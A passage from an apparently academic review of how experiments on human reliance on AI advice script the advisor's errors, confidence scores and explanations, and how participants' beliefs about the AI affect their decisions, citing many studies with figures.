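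An advisor that gets only the easiest fifth of questions wrong probably exaggerates language models' tendency to fail on easy questions. Its errors may also be more predictable than a language model's. A script usually gives every participant wrong advice on the same questions, whereas a live model may get an easy question right for one participant and wrong for the next. Randomising right and wrong advice within each question imitates this variation more closely, provided that the share of wrong advice on each question matches how often the model gets it wrong.

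For many tasks in this literature, human-like errors may be more realistic, and increasingly so as models improve. Better models get right the questions that are hard because they take skill, but other questions are hard because the available information does not settle the answer. A defendant with a long record may never offend again, and a speed-dater who gave glowing ratings may still decline a second date. People get such cases wrong because they follow the evidence, and a well-trained model will get them wrong for the same reason. An anti-human-like aid for predicting crime has to misjudge cases where the evidence points to the correct answer, which a competent model would seldom do. Anti-human-like scripts are useful for studying how people react to strange failures, but on tasks like these they are a poor guide to how much people would rely on a real system.

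Researchers can measure how often a model and people get the same questions wrong by running a current model on their questions and collecting unaided answers from a separate group, as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did with about 100 people per task. If a model and the person in the 100-question example shared 12 of the model's 20 errors, they would disagree on 21 questions, of which eight would count toward RSR and 13 toward RAIR, and the best joint score would be 88. A script can reproduce that overlap on average while the researcher decides which questions get wrong advice. If researchers report how well unaided people did on those questions, readers can compare the overreliance rate with rates from other studies.

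## The kind, pattern and timing of scripted errors

After choosing which questions get wrong advice, a researcher has to decide what the wrong advice will be, whether the mistakes will share a visible pattern, and when in the session they will occur. The content and pattern of a trained model's mistakes depend on its training, while those of a scripted advisor depend on how the researcher imagines a machine would fail.

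### How people invent a machine's mistakes

Jansen and Colombo (2022), in *Wizard of Errors*, watched ten industrial design students simulate the image recogniser of a smart kitchen worktop. A video showed someone adding 12 ingredients to bowls, one at a time. After each ingredient, the student chose what the recogniser would report and how confident it would be. They aimed for 50% accuracy on the first viewing and 70% on the second, with a running score on the screen. For every ingredient, the researchers had prepared the right label and four kinds of mistake:

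| Kind of error | Meaning | If the ingredient is oats |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | a wrong answer related to the right one | flour |
| Wild | a wrong answer with no apparent relation to the right one | carrots |
| Segmentation | the system picks out the wrong part of the scene | cinnamon |
| No recognition | the system gives no answer | no label |

The students mostly chose similarity errors and hardly ever wild ones. They picked mistakes from the labels that made sense to them, and said that sending an unrelated answer felt unnatural. They also assumed that the machine wouldn't know ingredients they didn't know themselves. They mislabelled coconut oil 85% of the time, compared with 32% for the other ingredients, and one student explained that they had never used it and weren't sure what it looked like. Coconut oil was one of 12 ingredients but accounted for about a fifth of all mistakes.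 The students gave higher confidence to right labels than to wrong ones. They were also slow to start making mistakes, so their accuracy averaged 59% when the target was 50%.

The participants were ten students from one faculty, choosing from options someone else had written, and Jansen and Colombo call the results preliminary. They didn't compare the students' mistakes with those of a trained recogniser, so some of the choices may have been realistic. A real system probably confuses oats with flour more often than with carrots, and a reasonably calibrated model is more confident when it is right. The coconut oil example is more worrying, because a student's cooking habits have little to do with what a camera can recognise.

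Researchers who write a script have more time than these students had but may well have the same instincts. Jansen and Colombo suggest setting the number of errors of each kind beforehand and letting software assign them at random.

### Misses and false alarms

An aid that gives yes-or-no advice on whether a scan shows a tumour can err by missing a tumour or by raising a false alarm. Suppose two aids each check 100 scans, 50 of which show a tumour, and both are right 80% of the time. They could still differ in the errors they make, with one missing 20 tumours and the other raising 20 false alarms.

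| | Aid that only misses | Aid that only raises false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that are right | 30 of 30 = 100% | 50 of 70 = 71% |
| All-clears that are right | 50 of 70 = 71% | 30 of 30 = 100% |

A sensible user would act on every alarm from the first aid and double-check its all-clears, and would do the reverse with the second. Researchers who study automation call acting on an alarm "compliance" and accepting an all-clear "reliance". Most research on AI advice uses "reliance" more broadly.

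People do adjust to the kind of error an aid tends to make. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), 68 participants monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone either to misses or to false alarms. Earlier studies had found that the two kinds of error affect behaviour differently, but this might have been because one was easier to notice, so Jackson and colleagues made them equally noticeable. Trust, as measured by questionnaire, fell by similar amounts with both kinds of error, but participants still complied more with alarms from the miss-prone aid and accepted more all-clears from the one prone to false alarms.

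An overreliance rate for yes-or-no advice therefore combines how often people act on false alarms with how often they accept misses, and the script determines how much each counts. In *AI Knows Best?*, three of the four wrong recommendations in each condition were false negatives, so the rate mostly reflects how people handled those. Many real detectors lean towards false alarms because a miss would do more harm. An experiment that simulates such a detector but divides its errors evenly will probably overstate how often people act on alarms and understate how often they accept all-clears. This is an inference from the drone experiment, which compared error types but didn't include an aid with evenly balanced errors.

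### Near misses and absurd answers

When a question has many possible answers, wrong advice can be nearly right or ridiculous. No published experiment seems to have compared the two directly. Most of the students in Jansen and Colombo's study expected similarity errors, in which the system mistakes one thing for something like it, to do less harm because users would understand them. One imagined putting a carrot on the worktop, seeing the system call it a strawberry, and concluding that "this is a stupid system". But the students were playing the machine, and nobody tested their expectations on users.

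Indirect evidence supports this. Papenmeier and colleagues found that people rated a classifier lower when they could spot its mistakes, and the 2022 experiments with loans and X-rays found that one glaring mistake made people depart further from later advice. An absurd recommendation should therefore reduce measured reliance both because people reject it and because they then think less of the advisor.

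If people follow plausible wrong advice more often than absurd wrong advice, a script that contains only plausible mistakes will overstate overreliance on a system that sometimes makes absurd ones. Suppose people follow 60% of plausible wrong advice and 10% of absurd wrong advice. If a quarter of a real model's mistakes are absurd, people will follow 47.5% of its wrong advice (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%), but an experiment using the script will measure 60%. The gap will be larger if the absurd answers also make people warier of the plausible ones.

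This would be easy to test. Researchers could randomly give each participant a right answer, a near miss or an absurd answer to the same questions, then compare how often the three groups follow identical advice afterwards. The test needs questions with more than two options, because a two-option question has only one wrong answer.

### Errors that people can learn to expect

People can work around an advisor's mistakes if they know where to expect them. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn this. Participants watched objects pass along an assembly line and decided whether each was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They couldn't judge the objects themselves, because the rule for defects was random. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button to get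 the correct answer and earn nothing. They got feedback every time, and could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

In the simplest version, Marvin was wrong about every object with a certain pair of features, such as small circles, and right about everything else. Under these payoffs, accepting Marvin's answer is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. If Marvin were right 80% of the time and its mistakes were random, someone who accepted every answer would break even on average, since 4 × 0.8 = 16 × 0.2. If the same number of mistakes were all about small circles, someone who had noticed this could earn 4 cents on four objects out of five by accepting only the other answers.

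People gradually learned such rules. One participant stopped accepting advice about small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes before round 45, when she had nearly worked out that colour didn't matter. Participants earned less when the rule had two parts, such as red squares or small circles, and generally earned less when the objects had more features.

Bansal and colleagues also made the rule less reliable. In two conditions, Marvin was wrong about 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and never wrong about the others. The share of people choosing the best action rose over time in both. In another condition, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, and the share stayed near 50%.

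The payoffs may explain part of that failure. When Marvin was wrong about 15% of the objects outside the rule, accepting its advice on them earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when it was always right about them. Participants therefore had less to gain from learning the rule, and lost little by always pressing the button. Each condition had only 25 participants, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter, which probably makes people look better at learning than they are.

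Errors scattered at random are even harder to predict than those in the hardest of these conditions, because there is no rule to find. Participants can learn how often the advisor is wrong, but not when. To make errors learnable, a researcher has to tie them to something participants can see and provide feedback and enough trials. Twenty questions with four errors would hardly be enough to learn even a clear rule.

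Later work has tested this less than one might expect. The coloured question sets in Dreyfuss and Raux's 2024 experiment made the AI's relative strengths easy to see, and most participants ended up with the best policy. Anthis and colleagues propose separating the "alignment" of an AI's pattern of failures with what the user expected from its "clarity", meaning how certain the user is about what the tool can do. For example, people rely on a pocket calculator without hesitation because they know what it can do, even though it is nothing like a person. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) notes that little research has yet compared different patterns of AI errors.

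Researchers can also tell people the pattern. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people descriptions of how well an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) report in their review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, that these descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI appropriately in three domains. By contrast, a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. People seem able to use information about where an AI fails, which a script with random errors can't provide.

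Scattered errors will therefore probably make people look worse at telling right advice from wrong than they would with a system whose failures they could learn, lowering both RAIR and RSR. The assembly-line experiment supports this, but only for a task people could not do themselves. The effect on overreliance alone is harder to predict. People who can't tell where the errors are might accept all the advice, or might override all of it if mistakes are as costly as Marvin's were.

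Scattered errors can still be realistic. Bansal and colleagues point out that a real model's failures may look random to users because the model uses information they can't see, or because the outcome is partly unpredictable. To choose a realistic pattern, a researcher would have to check whether features visible to participants predict the real system's errors.

### Early and late errors

In the best-known experiment on a single scripted mistake, *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017), people made forecasts with advice from a computer or a human expert. According to Quartz, 160 students forecast the scheduling of hospital rooms and got one bad recommendation about halfway through the 14 trials. Use of the computer's advice then fell from 70% to less than 45%, while use of the human's fell by only about 5%. Prahl and Van Swol confirm that the drop was significantly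 larger for the computer, although people had not generally preferred human advice. Everyone got the bad advice at about the same point, so the experiment shows how much a mid-session mistake can reduce the use of advice, but not whether an earlier one would reduce it more.

Prahl (2018), in *Mortal Versus Machine*, explains the result by noting that people expect machines to be almost perfect and humans to make occasional mistakes, so the same mistake is more surprising from a machine. In a follow-up with 20 trials, a new advisor took over after the tenth. Bad advice from a machine reduced its use more if the machine had replaced a human than if it had replaced another machine. The 2022 experiments with loans and X-rays showed, however, that machines don't always fare worse.

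*When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments that varied when an algorithm made a substantial error. If the error came when people had just started using the algorithm, they relied on it much less from then on. The drop was smaller and temporary if the error came after extended use. The timing had no significant effect when people had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions.

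A sensible learner would also show much of this pattern, so it isn't by itself evidence of an irrational attachment to first impressions. Suppose someone starts out as confident in an advisor as if she had seen it get eight of ten answers right. She then sees ten more answers, one of them wrong. If the wrong one comes first, her estimate of the advisor's accuracy falls from 80% to 73% (8/11) and then climbs to 85% (17/20). If it comes last, her estimate climbs to 89% (17/19) and then falls to 85%. The early error causes a bigger drop and keeps her estimate lower until the last answer, but she ends with the same estimate either way. To show an irrational first impression, a study would have to find that people who saw the same number of errors at different times still differ at the end.

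Other experiments had mixed results on the effect of early errors. In a rock-paper-scissors study accepted for publication in 2024, Ortner found that players underused an algorithm's advice, particularly after early errors. In an experiment by Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), 208 people evaluated 14 legal cases, and their trust fell after both early and late errors. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had people critically examine an AI's performance, hoping this would teach them when to rely on it. Participants instead relied on it less, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses so early.

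In an experiment with CAPTCHA puzzles, a series of consecutive errors lowered trust even though the system's average reliability was the same. Trust was also lower when the series came late than when there was no series. A questionnaire at the end of a session may exaggerate the effect of late errors, because people still remember them clearly.

Most scripts scatter errors to avoid long runs of them, which makes early errors common. If four errors fall at random among 20 questions, 51% of participants will see at least one in the first three. Only 3% of new users would see one that early with a system that is right 99% of the time. If participants can tell that the advice was wrong, a scripted study will therefore probably underestimate how much people rely on a system that works well for a long time before it fails. This is an inference from experiments in which early errors did more harm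 than later ones. The bias may be small in judge-advisor tasks, where people decide how far to follow each recommendation, since the timing effect vanished when people had more control. It should be smaller still when the errors are plausible and there is no feedback, because participants can't react to mistakes they don't notice.

### Falsehoods in generated text

A language model's advice may be several paragraphs long and contain one false detail among many true ones. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies and how errors entered each, although some, such as the meal experiment, involved no generated text. The methods range from deliberately inserting a false statement to waiting for one to occur.

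In a 2026 experiment by Liu and colleagues, 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a language model whose responses contained plausible misinformation inserted by the researchers. In the logs, the people who overrelied most tended to paste in whole paragraphs and to start without reading the task properly. Some accepted false information even after hesitating over it. Pak and colleagues (2025) mixed hallucinated answers with correct ones in a difficult quiz. They measured separately how well people told the two apart and how willing people were to accept answers in general, which an overreliance rate does not distinguish.

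Researchers can also provoke false answers. Kaate and colleagues (2025) had people ask an unanswerable question of an AI-generated persona (a fictional customer used in product research), which made up a response. Bean and colleagues (2026) instead let errors occur naturally. Their study had 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. Some participants used one of three language models, now dated, while a control group used whatever resources they normally would. On their own, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Most of the failures therefore arose in the exchange between person and model, and an experiment with planted falsehoods would not have produced them.

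Inserted falsehoods make a preset accuracy harder to interpret. Suppose an assistant gives 20 answers, each containing ten factual claims, and the researcher inserts one false claim into four of them. Then 80% of the answers are free of errors, but 98% of the claims are true. A participant who copies from a flawed answer might use the false claim or only the nine true ones, so the researcher has to check whether the falsehood affected the final decision before counting it as overreliance.

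The placement of the falsehoods matters for the same reason as Marvin's small circles. Blanchard and colleagues cite 2024 research finding that language models' hallucinations cluster at the limits of their knowledge. Inserting falsehoods at random would remove that pattern, so people who had learned to distrust a model on obscure details, for example, would look more gullible than they are. But an inserted falsehood can also contradict the genuine text around it, which would make it easier to spot and lead a study to underestimate overreliance. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. None of the studies in the review varied the type of content, so it is also unknown whether people check some false claims, such as a price or a medical dose, more carefully than others.

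## Confidence scores and explanations written by the experimenter

Many AI systems attach a confidence score or an explanation to each recommendation to help people tell right advice from wrong. A researcher who scripts the advice has to script these as well, and so decides how much they help. That choice can affect people's decisions as much as the preset accuracy does.

### Calibration and what it leaves out

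An AI's confidence is well calibrated if its recommendations are right as often as its scores imply, so that 80% of the recommendations it makes with 80% confidence are right. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the *n* recommendations into bins with similar scores and calculate

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of recommendations in bin *m*, accuracyₘ is the share of them that are right, and confidenceₘ is their average score. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration.

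Suppose a script contains seven right recommendations and three wrong ones, and the researcher has five scores of 80% and five of 60% to hand out. Here are three ways to do it:

| | Script A | Script B | Script C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice at 80% | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong advice at 80% | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Right advice at 60% | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Wrong advice at 60% | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
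| AUC | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

In script B, all of the recommendations with 80% confidence are correct, but only 40% of those with 60% confidence are. Accuracy differs from confidence by 0.2 in each bin, and each bin holds half of the recommendations, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.20.

The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well the scores separate right advice from wrong. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right recommendation has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Uninformative scores have an AUC of 0.5. Script B has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one right and one wrong recommendation. The right one has the higher score in 15 pairs and ties in six, so the AUC is 18/21, or 0.86.

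All three scripts have a set accuracy and an average confidence of 70%. Script A is perfectly calibrated, but script B is more useful. Someone who double-checks every recommendation at 60% would catch two of the three mistakes in script A, all three in script B and none in script C, where the five recommendations she checked would all be right. Changing script B's 80% scores to 100% and its 60% scores to 40% would make it perfectly calibrated too, and its AUC would stay at 0.86. A script that gave every recommendation 70% would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help anyone spot errors.

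Real models can also be well calibrated on average while giving their right and wrong answers the same confidence. According to *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), this happened on some of the datasets tested. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) measured the confidence of GPT-4.1 as it picked puzzle pieces from a partner's descriptions. It was right 53% of the time, but the probabilities it gave its chosen pieces averaged 97%, for an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.44. When the researchers separately asked the model how likely each piece was, the ECE fell to 0.15, but the AUC hardly changed (0.64 and 0.65).

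### High, medium and low confidence in 20 puzzles

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. People in a pilot study got only about 26% right, so most participants needed help.

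The researchers wrote the confidence labels in advance. On eight puzzles, the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, which they called calibrated. On seven others, which they called miscalibrated, it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. They assigned medium confidence to the remaining five to make the AI more believable.

Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 on the miscalibrated ones. High labels seem to have made people more likely to follow advice, and low labels less likely, whether the advice was right or wrong. Among people whose first answer was right, wrong advice misled more of them with a high label than with a low one. Fregosi and colleagues compare how often these people ended up wrong with how often they stayed right, using an odds ratio that equals 1 when the two are equally common. It was 0.46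 with the high label and 0.14 with the low one. The corresponding ratio for people who started out wrong and received right advice was about 0.5 with a high label and about 6 with a low one, so most of them stayed wrong when the right advice had a low label.

Calibration is a property of a set of scores, so a single recommendation can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. The two groups of puzzles differed in something closer to discrimination, which is how well scores separate right advice from wrong. On the eight calibrated puzzles, confidence was always high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong, and on the other seven this was reversed. Both patterns are more extreme than scripts B and C. The 18-point gap shows how much confidence labels can sway people, but it's a poor estimate of what a company would gain by improving a real model's calibration.

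The puzzles may also account for some of the gap, because each puzzle had the same advice and the same label for everyone, a problem Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge. A possible sign of this is that people resisted wrong advice at least as well with a medium label (0.07) as with a low one (0.14), although a medium label should have made the advice more persuasive. Randomly assigning the labels within each puzzle would have separated the effect of the labels from that of the puzzles.

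Participants rated advice with a high label as more useful than advice with a low label (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Their ratings depended much less on whether the label matched the correctness of the advice (2.21 against 2.09).

### Changing calibration or discrimination alone

An earlier study, *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), kept the AI's accuracy at 70% and set its average confidence score at 60%, 70% or 80%. The 126 participants guessed which city a photograph showed, and adopted the AI's advice 40%, 57% and 70% of the time, respectively. Their accuracy improved by 11.9 points with the 70% version, compared with 6.5 points with the underconfident AI and 7.2 with the overconfident one. Only about a quarter of those with a miscalibrated AI noticed which way it erred.

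In a second experiment, the researchers told people about the miscalibration and gave them feedback during a training phase. About three quarters then recognised it, but they also lost trust in the AI's predictions and rejected more good advice, so their results did not significantly improve. (Li and colleagues defined calibration by comparing average confidence with accuracy. By that definition, scripts A, B and C are all well calibrated.)

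Later work suggests that people can correct for miscalibration if they get enough practice. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's answer about which colour of moving dots was most common. The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so the AI's confidence was the only clue to whether it would be marked right. The AI was right half the time. Participants judged it "correct" or "wrong" 50 times, with feedback. Here is how often their judgements were right:

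| AI's confidence | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers modelled this learning with a straight line in log-odds. If the AI reports confidence *c*, the person believes that it is right with probability *v*, where

log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

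Here *b* is the person's baseline trust and *w* is how strongly she responds to the score. Each piece of feedback adjusts both. People started with a *b* of about 0.6, so they took a reported 50% as about 65%. To correct for an overconfident AI, they only had to lower *b*. For a reversed AI, they needed a negative *w*, and 44% of participants in that condition never learned to use its scores, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions.

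That experiment made learning unusually easy. The scores were so informative that an ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time, and participants had no opinion of their own to weigh against them. People might learn very little in 50 trials from signals as weak as those GPT-4.1 produced.

The same researchers had already tested discrimination directly. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-assisted Decision Making*, gave 110 people a dot task that did have a right answer, with feedback on all 100 trials. Four versions of the AI were right 66% of the time and differed in AUC. A fifth was less accurate but had a very high AUC:

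| AI's accuracy | AUC | People alone | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

With uninformative scores, people did about as well as if they had always followed the AI. With an AUC of 0.99, they could follow it when it was confident and use their own judgement otherwise. If the scores separated right from wrong advice perfectly, someone who is right with probability *q* alone and has an AI that is right with probability *p* would score *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*, assuming their errors are unrelated. This limit is 84% for the fourth version and 81% for the fifth, and people came fairly close to it with both. The AI that was wrong on 45% of trials helped them more than the AIs that were wrong on 34% but had an AUC of 0.89 or less.

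Two scripts with 66% accuracy led to final scores 11 points apart, only because the researchers drew the confidence values differently. This complicates any comparison of studies by set accuracy. Readers need the AUC as well as the set accuracy and average confidence.

Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores may not help people much if they fit badly with what people already know. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this in a card game with 703 participants. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a randomly drawn card was red or black, saw the AI's confidence that it was red, and guessed again. Each AI score applied to two piles, one with somewhat more red cards than the score implied and one with somewhat fewer, so the scores were exactly right on average.

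The researchers then biased which cards players saw. In one group, players saw too few red cards from piles that had more of them than the AI's score implied, and too many from piles that had fewer. Their own impressions therefore misled them in the cases where they might have improved on the AI's score. When players in this group started with the worse colour, they switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points less often than players in the groups without this conflict. Adjusting the AI's scores to account for players' own confidence helped by only about two points.

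### Doubts expressed in words

A language model can express doubt in a phrase instead of a number, and a researcher can decide where the phrase goes. Poelitz and colleagues did this with recordings of a person telling GPT-4.1 which puzzle pieces to place. The 210 participants took the role of the person giving instructions, who could not see the board. They read the AI's message after each move and chose whether to accept the move. Only 36% of the moves were right. The moves were genuine, but the researchers edited the messages:

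| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message describing the chosen piece exactly | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with doubts added to wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with doubts added when the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

For the third row, the researchers used the answer key to add a doubtful phrase to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. People then caught errors about as well as those who could see the board. For the fourth row, the researchers added the same phrases where GPT-4.1's own estimates were most spread out. Of the 42 moves they marked this way, 29 (69%) were wrong, barely more than the 64% expected from marking moves at random. When they added a doubtful phrase to a right move, acceptance fell from 87% to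 49%.

From these rates, people would have judged about 56% of the moves correctly with the description alone, 67% with doubts placed using the answer key, and 54% with doubts placed using the model's uncertainty. The difference between 56% and 54% is small and not significant, so the model's own doubts may not have reduced accuracy overall, but they didn't improve it. A study with only the third condition would have suggested that AI systems should voice their doubts. The fourth shows that the benefit depended on knowing the answers. Newer models might do better, but uncertainty also predicted errors only weakly for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, with AUCs for all three models between 0.55 and 0.66.

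The effect of showing uncertainty also depends on the level of detail. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on answers from language models, marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more without helping them find its errors. Marking the uncertainty of relations within the answer made people click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they used the marks as a substitute for checking.

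### Mazes with a path through the wall

People can use a confidence score to judge how far to trust an answer, and an explanation might let them check it. The evidence that explanations help is weaker. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), confidence levels helped people follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, but detailed reasoning had no immediate effect on reliance. In one of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, people got 49.8% of the questions right after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, although they had become more confident.

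Vasconcelos et al. suspected that such explanations fail because checking them takes as much effort as doing the task. If so, people should use an explanation when it makes checking much easier than doing the task. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The mazes were 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares.

People in pilot studies had solved 83.5% of the mazes alone, so the researchers set the simulated AI's accuracy at exactly 80%, hoping that neither side would have an obvious advantage. The two were matched only on average, because the researchers kept only those easy mazes that all their testers had solved. People were probably better than the AI on these and had more reason to follow it on the hard ones. The AI's mistakes were spread equally across mazes with short, medium and long solutions. After training, participants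 got no feedback, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

In the first study, half of the participants saw only the recommended exit, and the others also saw a highlighted path leading to it. The path was the true solution when the recommendation was right but went through a wall when the recommendation was wrong, so anyone who traced it carefully could find every mistake.

The highlighted path reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in the hard mazes. It made no difference in the easy mazes, which people could solve about as quickly as they could check the path. Vasconcelos et al. had also expected a reduction in overreliance in the medium mazes. The estimate was in that direction, but the range of plausible values included zero.

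The second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information, but people had to trace them through the maze step by step. Overreliance was higher than with the highlighted path in both medium and hard mazes, and no lower than with no explanation. The third study made mistakes in the hard mazes easier to see. One version stopped the path where it hit the wall, and another turned it blue from that point on. With the blue path, overreliance fell to 0%, though only 15 people saw it.

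Two more studies tested whether people weigh effort against reward. Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze reduced overreliance. Participants also gave up more pay to get the highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for the path than for written directions. Together the studies are good evidence that overreliance is partly a choice about effort. Buçinca and colleagues' forcing functions fit this account, since they make it take more effort to accept advice without thinking.

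### Why a script can expose errors that a model would hide

In the maze task, a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, so any path to a wrong exit must cross a wall. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, compare this to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. They argue that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the answer, and they call the maze task "unusual" in allowing this.

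Most explanations in this literature show which features influenced a prediction. An explanation of a predicted loan default might highlight the borrower's income and debts whether the prediction is right or wrong. It may describe the model's reasoning faithfully without indicating whether the borrower will repay. A better explanation method wouldn't fully solve this problem, because the information in a borrower's profile doesn't fully determine whether they will repay.

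Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, people with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. A 2025 reanalysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, associates explanations with better joint results when people also get feedback.

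A researcher who writes explanations by hand can choose how easily they expose the AI's errors. The wrong path could cross a wall in bright blue, cross it in the same colour as the rest, or appear as a list of 60 directions. The AI's accuracy and mistakes are the same in each version, but the measured overreliance can range from zero to the level found without explanations. In a task without proofs, the researcher has even more freedom. An explanation for a wrong loan prediction could cite a debt that isn't in the profile, which a careful reader would notice, or a real debt, which wouldn't reveal the error.

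A language model's explanations sometimes expose its errors by accident. Self-contradictions exposed some of the fictional model Theta's errors, but only a quarter of its explanations for wrong answers contained one. If a real model's explanations exposed the same share of its errors, and its other explanations had no effect, the benefit would be a quarter of that measured with scripted explanations that expose every error. The benefit would be smaller still if fluent explanations made people more willing to accept the remaining wrong answers.

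### Is it worth testing an ideal explanation?

Vasconcelos et al. used what they call "perfect" explanations so that a failure could not be due to poor quality. This is the best argument for scripting explanations. Studies with real explanations had found no reduction in overreliance, and nobody could tell whether the explanations were bad or people ignored them. The maze studies showed that people do use an explanation that is good enough and saves enough work. They also gave designers the goal of making it less work to check the AI's answer than to solve the task.

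The objection is that AI systems may be unable to produce explanations this good. Vasconcelos et al. concede that they don't in practice, and expected but did not test that worse explanations would reduce overreliance less. The highlighted path is closer to an answer key than to the output of most explanation methods. The blue path's 0% therefore doesn't show that explanations in general reduce overreliance, just as a study in which researchers placed doubts only on wrong moves wouldn't show that an AI's doubts generally do.

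The objection is weaker for tasks where a system can produce something checkable. Fok and Weld cite a factual question answered with a passage from a trusted source, which a reader can check in seconds. The exact descriptions in the puzzle experiment are another example. They only named the piece the AI had picked, which software could report reliably. They cut acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 57%.

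Failures with ideal explanations carry over to real systems better than successes do. If a flawless path does not reduce overreliance in an easy maze, a vaguer explanation is unlikely to do so in a similar task, so developers can skip building one. A success shows only the most a real system might achieve. To find out how much a real system could achieve, researchers can copy the puzzle experiment's design and test the ideal version alongside one that a current model produces. For explanations, they could show one group hand-written explanations and another group a language model's explanations for the same right and wrong answers.

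## Whether participants believe they are advised by an AI

When participants follow scripted advice, researchers interpret this as following an AI. This interpretation is valid only if participants believe the cover story, or would treat the advice the same way whatever they believed about its source. Collins objects that researchers rarely test such assumptions. A few have, and studies of deception in psychology and economics provide some of the missing evidence.

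### Does it matter what people believe?

The cleanest test of this belief's effect gives everyone the same advice and changes only its label. In a 2019 study by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, 202 people estimated the weight of a person in a photograph and received a second opinion of, for example, 163 pounds. One group read that an algorithm had computed it, and the other read that it was the average of earlier participants' estimates. People moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Labelling advice as a computer's can also make people less willing to use it. In a study by Prahl and Van Swol, forecasters who received one bad recommendation gave up on the advisor faster when they thought it was a computer than when they thought it was a human.

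Believing that an AI is helping can change people's behaviour even when it gives no advice. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022), people solved word puzzles either with no system or with what they believed was an adaptive AI, though nobody actually had any help. People expected to do better when they believed the AI was helping. Those with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but this is only a correlation, and good puzzle solvers may expect more of themselves. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), participants were faster and performed better with a sham AI even when the researchers had told them to expect it to perform poorly.

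So when a study compares people who have a scripted AI with people who have none, part of the difference may be a placebo effect. A real AI would presumably produce one too, so this matters mainly to researchers who want to isolate the effect of the advice.

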